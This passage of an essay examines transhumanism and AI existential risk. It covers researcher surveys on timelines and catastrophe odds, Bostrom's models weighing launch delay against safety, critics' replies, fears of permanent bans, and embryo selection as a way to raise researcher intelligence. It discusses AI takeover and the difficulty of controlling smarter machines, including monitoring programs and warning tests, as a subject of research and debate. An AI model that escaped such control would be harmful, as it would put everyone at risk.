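| Mean chance of an existential catastrophe | 24% | 8% |
| Thought that copying whole brains might contribute most | 46% | 0% |

The leading authors expected human-level machines only ten years later than the enthusiasts did, but thought them much less dangerous. Their average estimate of 8 per cent is still a large probability for the end of humanity, but it comes from 29 people, and the 71 who did not answer may have been the ones who thought the questions silly. Müller and Bostrom had tried to reach such sceptics. Their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided, and they kept words like "singularity"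 out of the questions to avoid revealing which camp they belonged to. But the invitation, as they reproduce it, also said that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

Others who used the results tended to leave out these cautions. Based on the survey of top-cited authors, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) said that AI scientists "strongly expect" human-level machines this century.

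In 2016 Etzioni ran his own poll, asking 193 Fellows of AAAI, distinguished researchers honoured by the association, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the people who should know saw AI as a threat to humanity.

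His sample was better than Bostrom's, but his question could not support his conclusion. Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". Similarly, most people who expect serious harm from climate change think the worst of it is more than 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 15 per cent or higher.

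Dafoe and Russell also claimed that the two polls were entirely consistent, which is nearly right. Someone who gave even odds to human-level machines by 2050, and even odds to superintelligence within another thirty years, would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years". The 25 per cent who told him "never" are harder to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which only 4 per cent thought that the chance of human-level machines would never reach even odds. The gap suggests that Etzioni had found sceptics whom the earlier poll missed. In his answer Etzioni stood by his data but apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

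Later surveys reached far more people. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, began polling machine learning authors in 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. It had expanded the survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, and offered payment for taking part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, noting that another large survey of researchers had a response rate of 4 per cent. A sceptic could still object to who ran the survey, since Grace had worked at MIRI and her *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) announced $49,310 from the Puerto Rico grants.

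Respondents in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than respondents had estimated the year before. Their mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 9 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent. The comparison with the 2013 figure of 8 per cent is rough because the samples and questions differ, but it suggests that researchers had changed their minds much more about when powerful AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be.

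In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Many researchers evidently thought the danger was real, though hardly anyone was working on it then.

### How far the gulf closed

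Khatchadourian wrote in November 2015 that the gulf between the transhumanists and the scientific community was "slowly shrinking". He was right about the willingness to discuss and research control. AAAI's magazine had published the research agenda, and AAAI's president was working on one of the problems. The transhumanists had also moved closer to the scientific community. MIRI now wrote technical papers for academic workshops and had dropped "Singularity" from its name.

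Researchers still disagreed about what to do first. Most of those who had begun to think about ethics were concerned with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom was dismayed when Khatchadourian asked him about this. He feared that such problems would "swallow up" the longer-term ones, though he allowed that they might also build bridges. Selman told the Puerto Rico audience that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus about how to respond. He suggested adding safeguards to AI systems, including separate programs to monitor the main one.

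Hinton's views show that sorting researchers into believers and sceptics can be misleading. At the Royal Society in 2015, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, which sounds like Etzioni's position. But when Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control such a machine, Hinton said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He also put himself in "the camp that is hopeless" about how governments would use AI. He still carried on with the research because, as he had admitted to Bostrom, he found the prospect of discovery too tempting.

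In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once expected machines smarter than people to be thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. The press described this as a change of heart, though he had changed his mind only about when such machines would arrive, having already doubted in 2015 that anyone could control them.

That month Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had mentioned only "pitfalls". LeCun, who had signed that letter, did not sign the new statement, and called the fear that AI would take over ridiculous. He and Hinton had been able to agree on the 2015 letter because it did not address whether AI might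 take over.

None of this made AI researchers into transhumanists. Believing that AI is dangerous requires believing that people can build very capable machines, perhaps soon, and that controlling them is difficult. Transhumanism is a view about what people should want, so a researcher can accept both of those claims without wanting to live for a thousand years or become software. Of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, none picked copying whole brains as a promising route to human-level AI, although nearly half of the AGI group did. The question was about routes to AI, not immortality, but the result shows how little the transhumanists' favourite technology interested the people whose support they had won on risk.

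The separation has since widened. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and the institute counts more than 134,000 signatures. In March 2026 the institute published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which presents a choice between AI that replaces people and AI that strengthens them and their communities. When Bill Joy proposed giving up dangerous lines of research in 2000, Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop a technology with so much commercial potential, but by 2025 some of the most eminent AI researchers were asking governments to try.

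## The argument that enthusiasm for enhancement and caution about AI are compatible

Bostrom did as much as anyone to persuade AI researchers that superintelligence might be dangerous, but he also hoped they would build it. In a 2015 talk at the Royal Society in London, he began by assuring an audience of accomplished researchers, mostly from outside his circle, that he was no Luddite. He said it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence as far as it could go, and called it the portal through which humanity has to pass to realise its long-term potential. He then urged the audience to consider the danger of building an AI without regard to its ethical design.

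He once reminded Khatchadourian that his background was transhumanism, whose character he described as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading" and an impatient demand for life-extension pills. Someone who thinks that people must be either for a technology or against it may hear the talk as a contradiction, or as politeness towards his hosts. But Bostrom's caution follows from his hopes if several premises are true:

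1. A posthuman future could be far better than any life people can lead now.
2. Superintelligence may be the way to reach it.
3. A badly built superintelligence could destroy that future for ever.
4. Taking more care lowers the chance of this.
5. Care takes time, but the delay costs less than the reduction in risk is worth.
6. Therefore people who want a posthuman future should want AI developers to take care, even if they have to wait longer for it.

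In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Bostrom said that when he tried to convey how good the world could become, he felt as if he were living in a room with a low ceiling. He feared that the transition would go wrong and produce "just endless paperclips". He later wrote a book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), arguing that human life could stay meaningful even if machines did all the work and nobody lacked anything. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) suspects that most readers will react to the book's scenarios with something closer to "yuck".

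Bostrom answers such readers with an example. He asked Khatchadourian to imagine the great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans. They might have listed unlimited bananas among the advantages and missed nearly everything else that makes human life worth having. The example shows that a mind may fail to see what it would gain by becoming more intelligent. The same limit makes the first premise hard to check, because people who cannot imagine posthuman life cannot easily tell whether it would be good. The apes that remained apes also fared badly, as Bostrom points out when he compares people facing superintelligence to gorillas.

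An audience member at the Royal Society disputed the premise about care in design. He said that nobody can control even basic computer worms, and that people would have to work with an advanced AI, or for it, because they could not contain it. Bostrom admitted to some frustration that people tended to think the problem either was hopeless or would solve itself, since both views implied that nobody needed to make an effort. Bostrom was right that care in design matters only if the outcome depends on it. But someone who thinks the problem is hopeless still has an excellent reason not to build the machine, and Yudkowsky eventually took roughly this position.

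### What follows from the premises

The premises easily show that enthusiasm for enhancement is consistent with caution about AI. Someone can look forward to a flight to Australia and still want the mechanics to check the engines. The point needs making only because some people called AI safety research "anti-AI", which implied that a person couldn't both want AI and worry about it.

It is harder to show that hope for enhancement supports caution about AI. A more valuable future makes any given reduction in risk worth more, but it also makes each year of waiting a greater loss, at least for people who may die before that future arrives. Hope is therefore a reason for both care and haste, and which reason is stronger depends on the premise about delay.

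Some transhumanists go further and suggest that whatever makes a person hopeful about AI should also make them afraid of it. This is true of evidence that machines will become more powerful, but not of evidence that people will be able to control them. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that machines will become powerful enough to end ageing, and a 75 per cent chance that people will be able to control such machines, should put the chance of the benefits at 15 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent. If a new result raises the chance of powerful machines to 60 per cent, both figures triple, to 45 and 15 per cent. But if another result then raises the chance of control to 90 per cent, the chance of the benefits rises to 54 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. Yudkowsky's view of control shifted in the opposite direction in 2002, when he lost his confidence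 that superintelligence would be good but still thought it would be as powerful as before.

### A delay of ten million years

How much is lost through delay depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also did the calculation for biological humans alone. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives a second.

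Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although he acknowledged that the argument appears to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, and raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years in exchange for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually apply the phrase to the loss of the whole future through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay.

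That comparison depends on how long the future lasts relative to the delay, not on its vast populations, which multiply the loss from delay and the gain from safety equally. The figure of ten million years also depends on nothing else going wrong in the meantime. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers have one chance in 1,000 each year of ending civilisation for good, and that a well-made superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year delay then lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so a one-point reduction in the risk from AI offsets a delay of about ten years. Binder (2021) examined this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

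Someone who counts all future people should therefore favour caution while safety research is making reasonable progress, but need not favour waiting millions of years. If research halves a 20 per cent risk in ten years, it removes ten percentage points in exchange for about one.

### A year's delay for people now alive

Transhumanists usually want long lives for themselves and people they know, so waiting even a century would defeat the purpose. Bostrom recognised this in 2003, when he considered the person-affecting view that an action matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, he wrote, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it rash to give less than a 1 per cent chance that some people then alive would survive to enjoy the benefits of space settlement.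 Those people could lose this enormous benefit through extinction or by dying of old age first, so they had to balance safety against speed.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If a well-made superintelligence would end ageing and disease as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would deprive 0.75 per cent of people of their chance of a very long life. For people now alive, the harm and benefit of that delay would balance if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points.

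The exact figure is a little lower, because some of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. A year's work has to reduce the risk of killing everyone by 0.68 of a percentage point if launching now carries a 10 per cent risk, and by 0.38 of a point if it carries a 50 per cent risk. Two transhumanists with identical hopes can therefore disagree about a pause. If the risk is now 20 per cent, one who expects a year of research to reduce it to 18 per cent should wait, while one who expects it to fall only to 19.9 per cent should not.

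This estimate assumes that the new medicine would reach everyone at once, although poor people usually get new treatments late, and that it would prevent every death, including those from wars and car crashes. It gives the death of a woman of ninety the same weight as that of a child, since both would lose the same long future. It leaves out everyone not yet born. It also assumes that the delay itself lowers the risk, which will be false if the laboratories spend the year on something other than reducing it.

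### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), more than two decades after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom returned to the interests of people now alive, which surprised many of his admirers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Bostrom replied that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had.

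His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

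Few people face that choice, because they can also wait for a safer machine. Bostrom's next model therefore asks when to launch. Let *P* be the current risk of catastrophe, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. His condition for the best launch date amounts to waiting as long as

*r* · *P* > *m*₀ · (1 − *P*) − *m*₁

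The left side is the speed at which the risk is falling. The right side is the rate at which people who would have survived the launch are dying, with a small correction for the life everyone enjoys while waiting. The table gives some of his results. A fall of 10 per cent a year reduces a risk of 20 per cent to 18 per cent after one year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
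|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

When safety research is fast, the AI is soon safe enough to launch, so the wait is short. When research is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk, so under the model the best choice is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The longest waits are best when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace.

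One of the model's assumptions makes delay look more harmful than it is. Bostrom sets the death rate before superintelligence at 2.5 per cent a year, because a constant rate of that size gives an average of 40 remaining years. But many people now alive are young, and only about 0.75 per cent of the total will die in the coming year. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of eight months at Bostrom's rate and more than eleven years at a constant 0.75 per cent. The death rate among people now alive will climb as they age, so the best answer lies between the two, but it is a good deal longer than eight months.

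The results also change with how people value time. With an even chance of catastrophe that falls by 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again, and if each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He is more confident of the general pattern, in which long delays are best only in fairly special circumstances.

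In a more elaborate version, he separates the time before anyone can build a general AI from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the AI is built, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. This rapid progress might last for weeks or months, followed by about another year of slower but still productive work. He therefore thinks the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and pause there for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases he would even speed up earlier development to reach the pause sooner.

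He also considers tests that give some warning of danger. The tests he imagines are poor, since a machine with an even chance of killing everyone would pass half of them. They still improve the outcome, because developers can launch early after a run of passes and wait after a run of failures. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

The compatibility argument still holds, though in a weaker form than in *Astronomical Waste*. If only people now alive count, their hopes for a longer life justify a delay that quickly removes a large risk, but not waiting decades for small improvements.

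### Replies to the paper

Bostrom wrote that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy". A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit had warned in the comments on the paper's forum version that people would quote a narrow calculation as if it showed that acceleration was desirable.

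Kulveit's main objection was that the paper measures people's interests by the length and quality of their lives and ignores most of what they want. Many people want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for relatives. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young might accept an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and these effects would roughly cancel out. This is a fair answer about living relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

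Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, objected more strongly to counting only existing people. He thought this assumption had determined the answer before any modelling began, and that earlier generations who reasoned the same way would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality. He asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was sure they would call it a catastrophe, though nobody would have lost anything under the paper's assumptions. Another participant was less sure how much people care about the distant future. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

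Bostrom thought the person-affecting view might be one part of a sound moral view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implies, as philosophers normally do. He did not claim that the view was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. But Habryka had a point about the wording, since Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusion without adding that this holds only if existing people are the only ones who count.

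One reader tested how much depends on that restriction by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a selfish person would do best to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone content with 1,008 years could wait eleven years, so a fairly small concern for posterity changes the recommendation from hurrying to waiting about a decade. By the model's formula, the risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

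Another reader described a bargain with the same arithmetic as the simplest model, in which someone kills 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would think the bargain monstrous. It has one advantage over Bostrom's gamble, which is that the survivors could carry on the human race. Bostrom answered that he had meant the simplest model to show only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, and that his later models took account of other things that matter. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same.

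The surgical comparison has another weakness, which Häggström considers serious. A patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, whereas the builders of a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström thinks that requiring every person on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to find it absurd if they were offered a life of a thousand years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, and Bostrom did not ask people whether they would accept the risk either.

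Other readers complained that the paper hardly considers ways of surviving without superintelligence. If medicine slowed ageing by other means, fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed. Bostrom agreed. He suggested that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly put off superintelligence for fifty, because their risk of dying during the whole wait would be lower than their current risk over ten years. Cryonics would have a similar effect if it worked and people used it, though Bostrom noted that hardly anyone signs up. Here enthusiasm for enhancement directly supports caution about AI, since every success in extending life without superintelligence gives people more time to make superintelligence safe.

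### Whether hope distorts the estimates

Daniel Hill, a philosopher who befriended Bostrom when both were graduate students in London, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew naturally out of his "understandable desire to live forever". Someone with that desire has a motive to believe that the technology to fulfill it is near and safe. Yudkowsky blamed a similar motive for his own early mistakes.

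Simple wishful thinking does not explain why both men came to believe that the thing they most wanted might kill them. But the transhumanists' fear is not independent of their hope. The desire to live for ever could lead someone to exaggerate how powerful machines will become, and therefore to exaggerate both the benefits and the danger. Their fear is thus not especially good evidence, even though it runs against their wishes. A sceptic who suspects them of bias should look hardest at the claims about power that the hope and the fear have in common.

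The premise about delay is more open to bias, because people who expect to die soon gain most from an early launch. Bostrom makes this point himself about the old and the sick. In 2015, at 42, he spoke with annoyance about the first signs of his own decline, and he was in his fifties when he published the timing paper. His personal stake is a reason to check the assumptions that favour haste, but it does not show that the paper is biased, since a patient who badly wants an operation may still calculate his chances correctly. The figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom admits he chose somewhat arbitrarily, has little effect in the basic timing model, where replacing it with a million years shortens a wait of 9.4 years to 9.1. The constant death rate of 2.5 per cent makes a much larger difference.

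Häggström worries more about the paper's readers. He writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is clever enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's reasoning, but that high intelligence does not protect people against motivated reasoning, and that Amodei is already strongly motivated to press ahead. Binder's model suggests that the problem goes beyond one company. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be best for humanity, so better safety techniques may encourage them to launch machines they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

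### A pause that never ends

Some transhumanists who accept the case for care fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Bostrom calls this a "permaban" and suggests two ways it might happen. People may fully intend to launch but always prefer to do it a little later, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. Even without such procrastination, the halt could persist if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Waiting a few decades would always be in their interest, and by the time those decades had passed, a new generation with the same interest would have replaced them.

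How much a transhumanist should worry about a pause becoming permanent depends on how much they value a future without superintelligence. Suppose that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20 per cent to 10 but might become a permanent ban, and that a posthuman future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. If an unenhanced human future is also worth 0, the pause does more harm than good once the chance of a permanent ban exceeds 11 per cent. If that future is worth half as much as a posthuman one, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. If it is worth more than 80 per cent as much, even a certain ban is better than launching now. Bostrom's definitions of existential risk cover both permanent stagnation and extinction, and anyone who also considers the two equally bad will be very wary of bans.

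He thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company could pause to test its machine until its rivals caught up. That pause could hardly become permanent, but he estimates that the leading companies are only a few months ahead, so it would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, particularly if it grew out of a popular movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced international ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue in any country. Without strict enforcement, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states.

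Bostrom himself expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. One participant in the forum discussion doubted that any regime could maintain a ban for long without superintelligence to help it. This doubt has some historical support, since few political arrangements have lasted even 500 years. The worry about postponement is more reasonable for people now alive, because a ban of only sixty years could deprive them of everything they hope for from superintelligence. Häggström's requirement of majority consent could have the same effect if most people would answer as he predicts.

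A transhumanist can reduce this risk by asking for a pause that ends on a set date or when certain conditions are met. Conditions are better in principle, because nobody knows beforehand how long the research will take. But Bostrom doubts that officials could define sensible conditions precisely enough, and a badly drafted condition that no machine could meet would make the pause permanent.

### People who do not want a posthuman future

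Many people reject the argument's first premise. One reader of Bostrom's paper observed that a large part of humanity, including plenty of educated, nonreligious people, distrusts attempts to transform human life and readily cites Icarus or Frankenstein. Some of them find biological immortality almost as repellent as extinction. The compatibility argument gives them no reason for caution, because it depends on wanting to protect a future they don't want.

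People who aren't transhumanists have a simpler reason for caution. They don't want themselves or their children to die in an AI catastrophe. They expect little from superintelligence, so they lose little by delaying it, and their case for caution is stronger than a transhumanist's. They may join transhumanists in supporting a pause, but they have no reason to want it to end. If they are the majority, a transhumanist who helps them win may get the permanent ban he feared.

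In Bostrom's simplest model, too, the highest risk worth taking is zero if life after superintelligence is neither longer nor better by a person's own standards. Bostrom also considers a milder version of this attitude, which he calls the "full cup", in which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because people expect to spend them ill and lonely, and that superintelligence would restore their health and keep their friends alive. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, even in poor health. But the patients were choosing about a single year, so their answers are little evidence of whether they would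 want another thousand.

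## Human enhancement as a proposed protection against AI

Some transhumanists argue that human enhancement would make AI less dangerous. One proposal is to raise human intelligence until people can solve the AI control problem. Another is to connect brains to computers so that people can keep pace with AI.

### Halting AI to make people cleverer

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, proposed augmenting human intelligence in their 2025 book. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's central claim that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They suggest using the worldwide halt they call for to augment human intelligence, in the hope that much smarter researchers could solve a problem that present researchers have failed to solve.

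If Yudkowsky was right in 2000 that AI is easier to develop than enhanced humans, AI will arrive first unless somebody stops it, which is now a reason for halting AI development.

The two men do not want the halt to last forever. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an article hostile to the book, cites a 2024 report in which MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Augmentation offers a way to end the halt, which should reassure transhumanists who fear a permanent ban.

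A halt to large AI training runs might slow the biological research that augmentation needs. Yudkowsky called for such a halt in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), but wrote that he might exempt AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban.

### What embryo selection could achieve

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, examined one way of raising intelligence. Carl Shulman worked on the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. The method adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

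1. Doctors collect several eggs from a woman and fertilise them in a laboratory. A typical attempt yields about five usable embryos.
2. A technician removes one or a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA.
3. A computer calculates a polygenic score for each embryo. It adds up a large number of genetic variants, and gives each one a weight according to how strongly it goes with intelligence in large studies of adults.
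4. Doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb.

Nobody alters a gene, so the couple could have had the same child by chance. The average gain in IQ over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = *s* × *e*(*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos, and *e*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos will usually be. The value of *e*(*n*) is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

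Shulman and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that their simulation of 10 million couples gave an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The formula gives the same result for ten embryos, and about 4 points for two, 19 for 100 and 24 for 1,000. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 only roughly doubles the gain, because improvements on the best embryo so far become rarer and smaller as the number of embryos grows.

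These figures assume a perfect score, which captures every inherited difference in intelligence. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real score. If a score explains a share *v* of the differences in IQ among unrelated people, then *s* = 15 × √(*v*/2), where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population and dividing by two accounts for the greater similarity of siblings. Shulman and Bostrom's value of *s* corresponds to a *v* of 50 per cent. The paper's score explained 4.3 per cent, which lowers *s* to 2.2 and the expected gain from ten embryos to 3.4 points. Simulations in the paper paired the genomes of young Greek men to produce imaginary offspring, and gave slightly smaller gains of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five.

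Scores have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings. Within families, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a rise of about 0.45 standard deviations in intelligence. By the same method, *s* is about 4.8.

| Estimate | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
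| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect score | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, score of 2019 | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Calculated from the score of 2026 | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |

The newest figures are probably overestimates. They include a correction for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, and without it the gain from ten embryos falls to just under 6 points. This is close to the 6-point maximum that a geneticist calculated from earlier studies of siblings in the blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The researchers also kept the formula for their score secret because a commercial product is based on it, so nobody else can check how well it predicts.

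Even a good average gain does not guarantee much for any one couple. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children to see what would have happened if the parents had selected for height, which genetic scores predict much better than intelligence. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five families that child was shorter than the average of the siblings. Karavani and colleagues also warned that selecting for intelligence would raise the risk of autism and anorexia, though the 2026 study found no substantial harm of this kind.

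IVF wastes much of the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long online cost-benefit analysis, accounted for these losses in two groups of real patients. Using the scores available in 2016, it estimated a feasible gain of 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

Shulman and Bostrom did not expect ordinary selection to change the world quickly either, predicting "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They saw much greater potential in iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and select again. If each cycle took six months, ten cycles would take five years instead of two or three centuries. At 11.5 points a cycle, they would add 115 points, though the real gain would be smaller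 because selection uses up genetic variation.

According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is that eggs and sperm are hard to make from embryonic stem cells. The process would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

### A generation of waiting

A child conceived in late 2026 might finish a doctorate around 2052, at about 25. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and many people at the leading AI companies expect it much sooner. Embryo selection therefore cannot protect anyone from AI unless a halt to AI development lasts about 25 years. Iterated selection would need a longer halt, because nobody can do it yet.

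The wait would have a serious drawback for transhumanists, because at the present rate more than 1.5 billion people would die during those 25 years, including many who had hoped superintelligence would save them.

The first generation might not be worth the wait. Suppose that a million selected children gain 7 points on average, with the usual spread of scores. About 5,600 of them would then score above 145, instead of 1,350. But on the usual distribution, the United States alone already has some 450,000 people in that range, and hardly any of them work on controlling AI. Persuading one in a hundred of them to take up the subject would add about 4,500 researchers, and that effort could begin now. Selection would add about as many only if all 4,250 of the extra high scorers took it up.

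Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal makes more sense if the aim is to produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive. Ordinary embryo selection cannot reliably do that, but iterated selection might. A treatment that worked on adults might too, and would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no drug or gene therapy yet makes a healthy adult much more intelligent.

### Whether cleverer people would build AI faster

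Shulman and Bostrom call human capital, meaning people's skills and abilities, a major input to scientific progress. That progress includes AI research, so enhancement could hasten the development of dangerous AI as well as ways to control it. Suppose that at the present pace people will build a superintelligence in 20 years and learn to control one in 40. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of work, they will take 10 and 20 years. The gap shrinks from 20 years to 10, but people still build a superintelligence before they can control it. To close the gap while doubling the speed of other AI research, enhancement would have to make control research four times as fast.

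Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that human enhancement would probably help people control AI more than it would help them build it. Engineers can improve AI by trial and error and by buying faster computers, but they may have to get control right at the first attempt, which takes foresight. This is plausible as a claim about ability, but it leaves out what intelligent people choose to work on. Hinton and the young Yudkowsky both chose to advance AI. If machine intelligence can serve almost any goal, as Yudkowsky says, the intelligence of enhanced people presumably can too.

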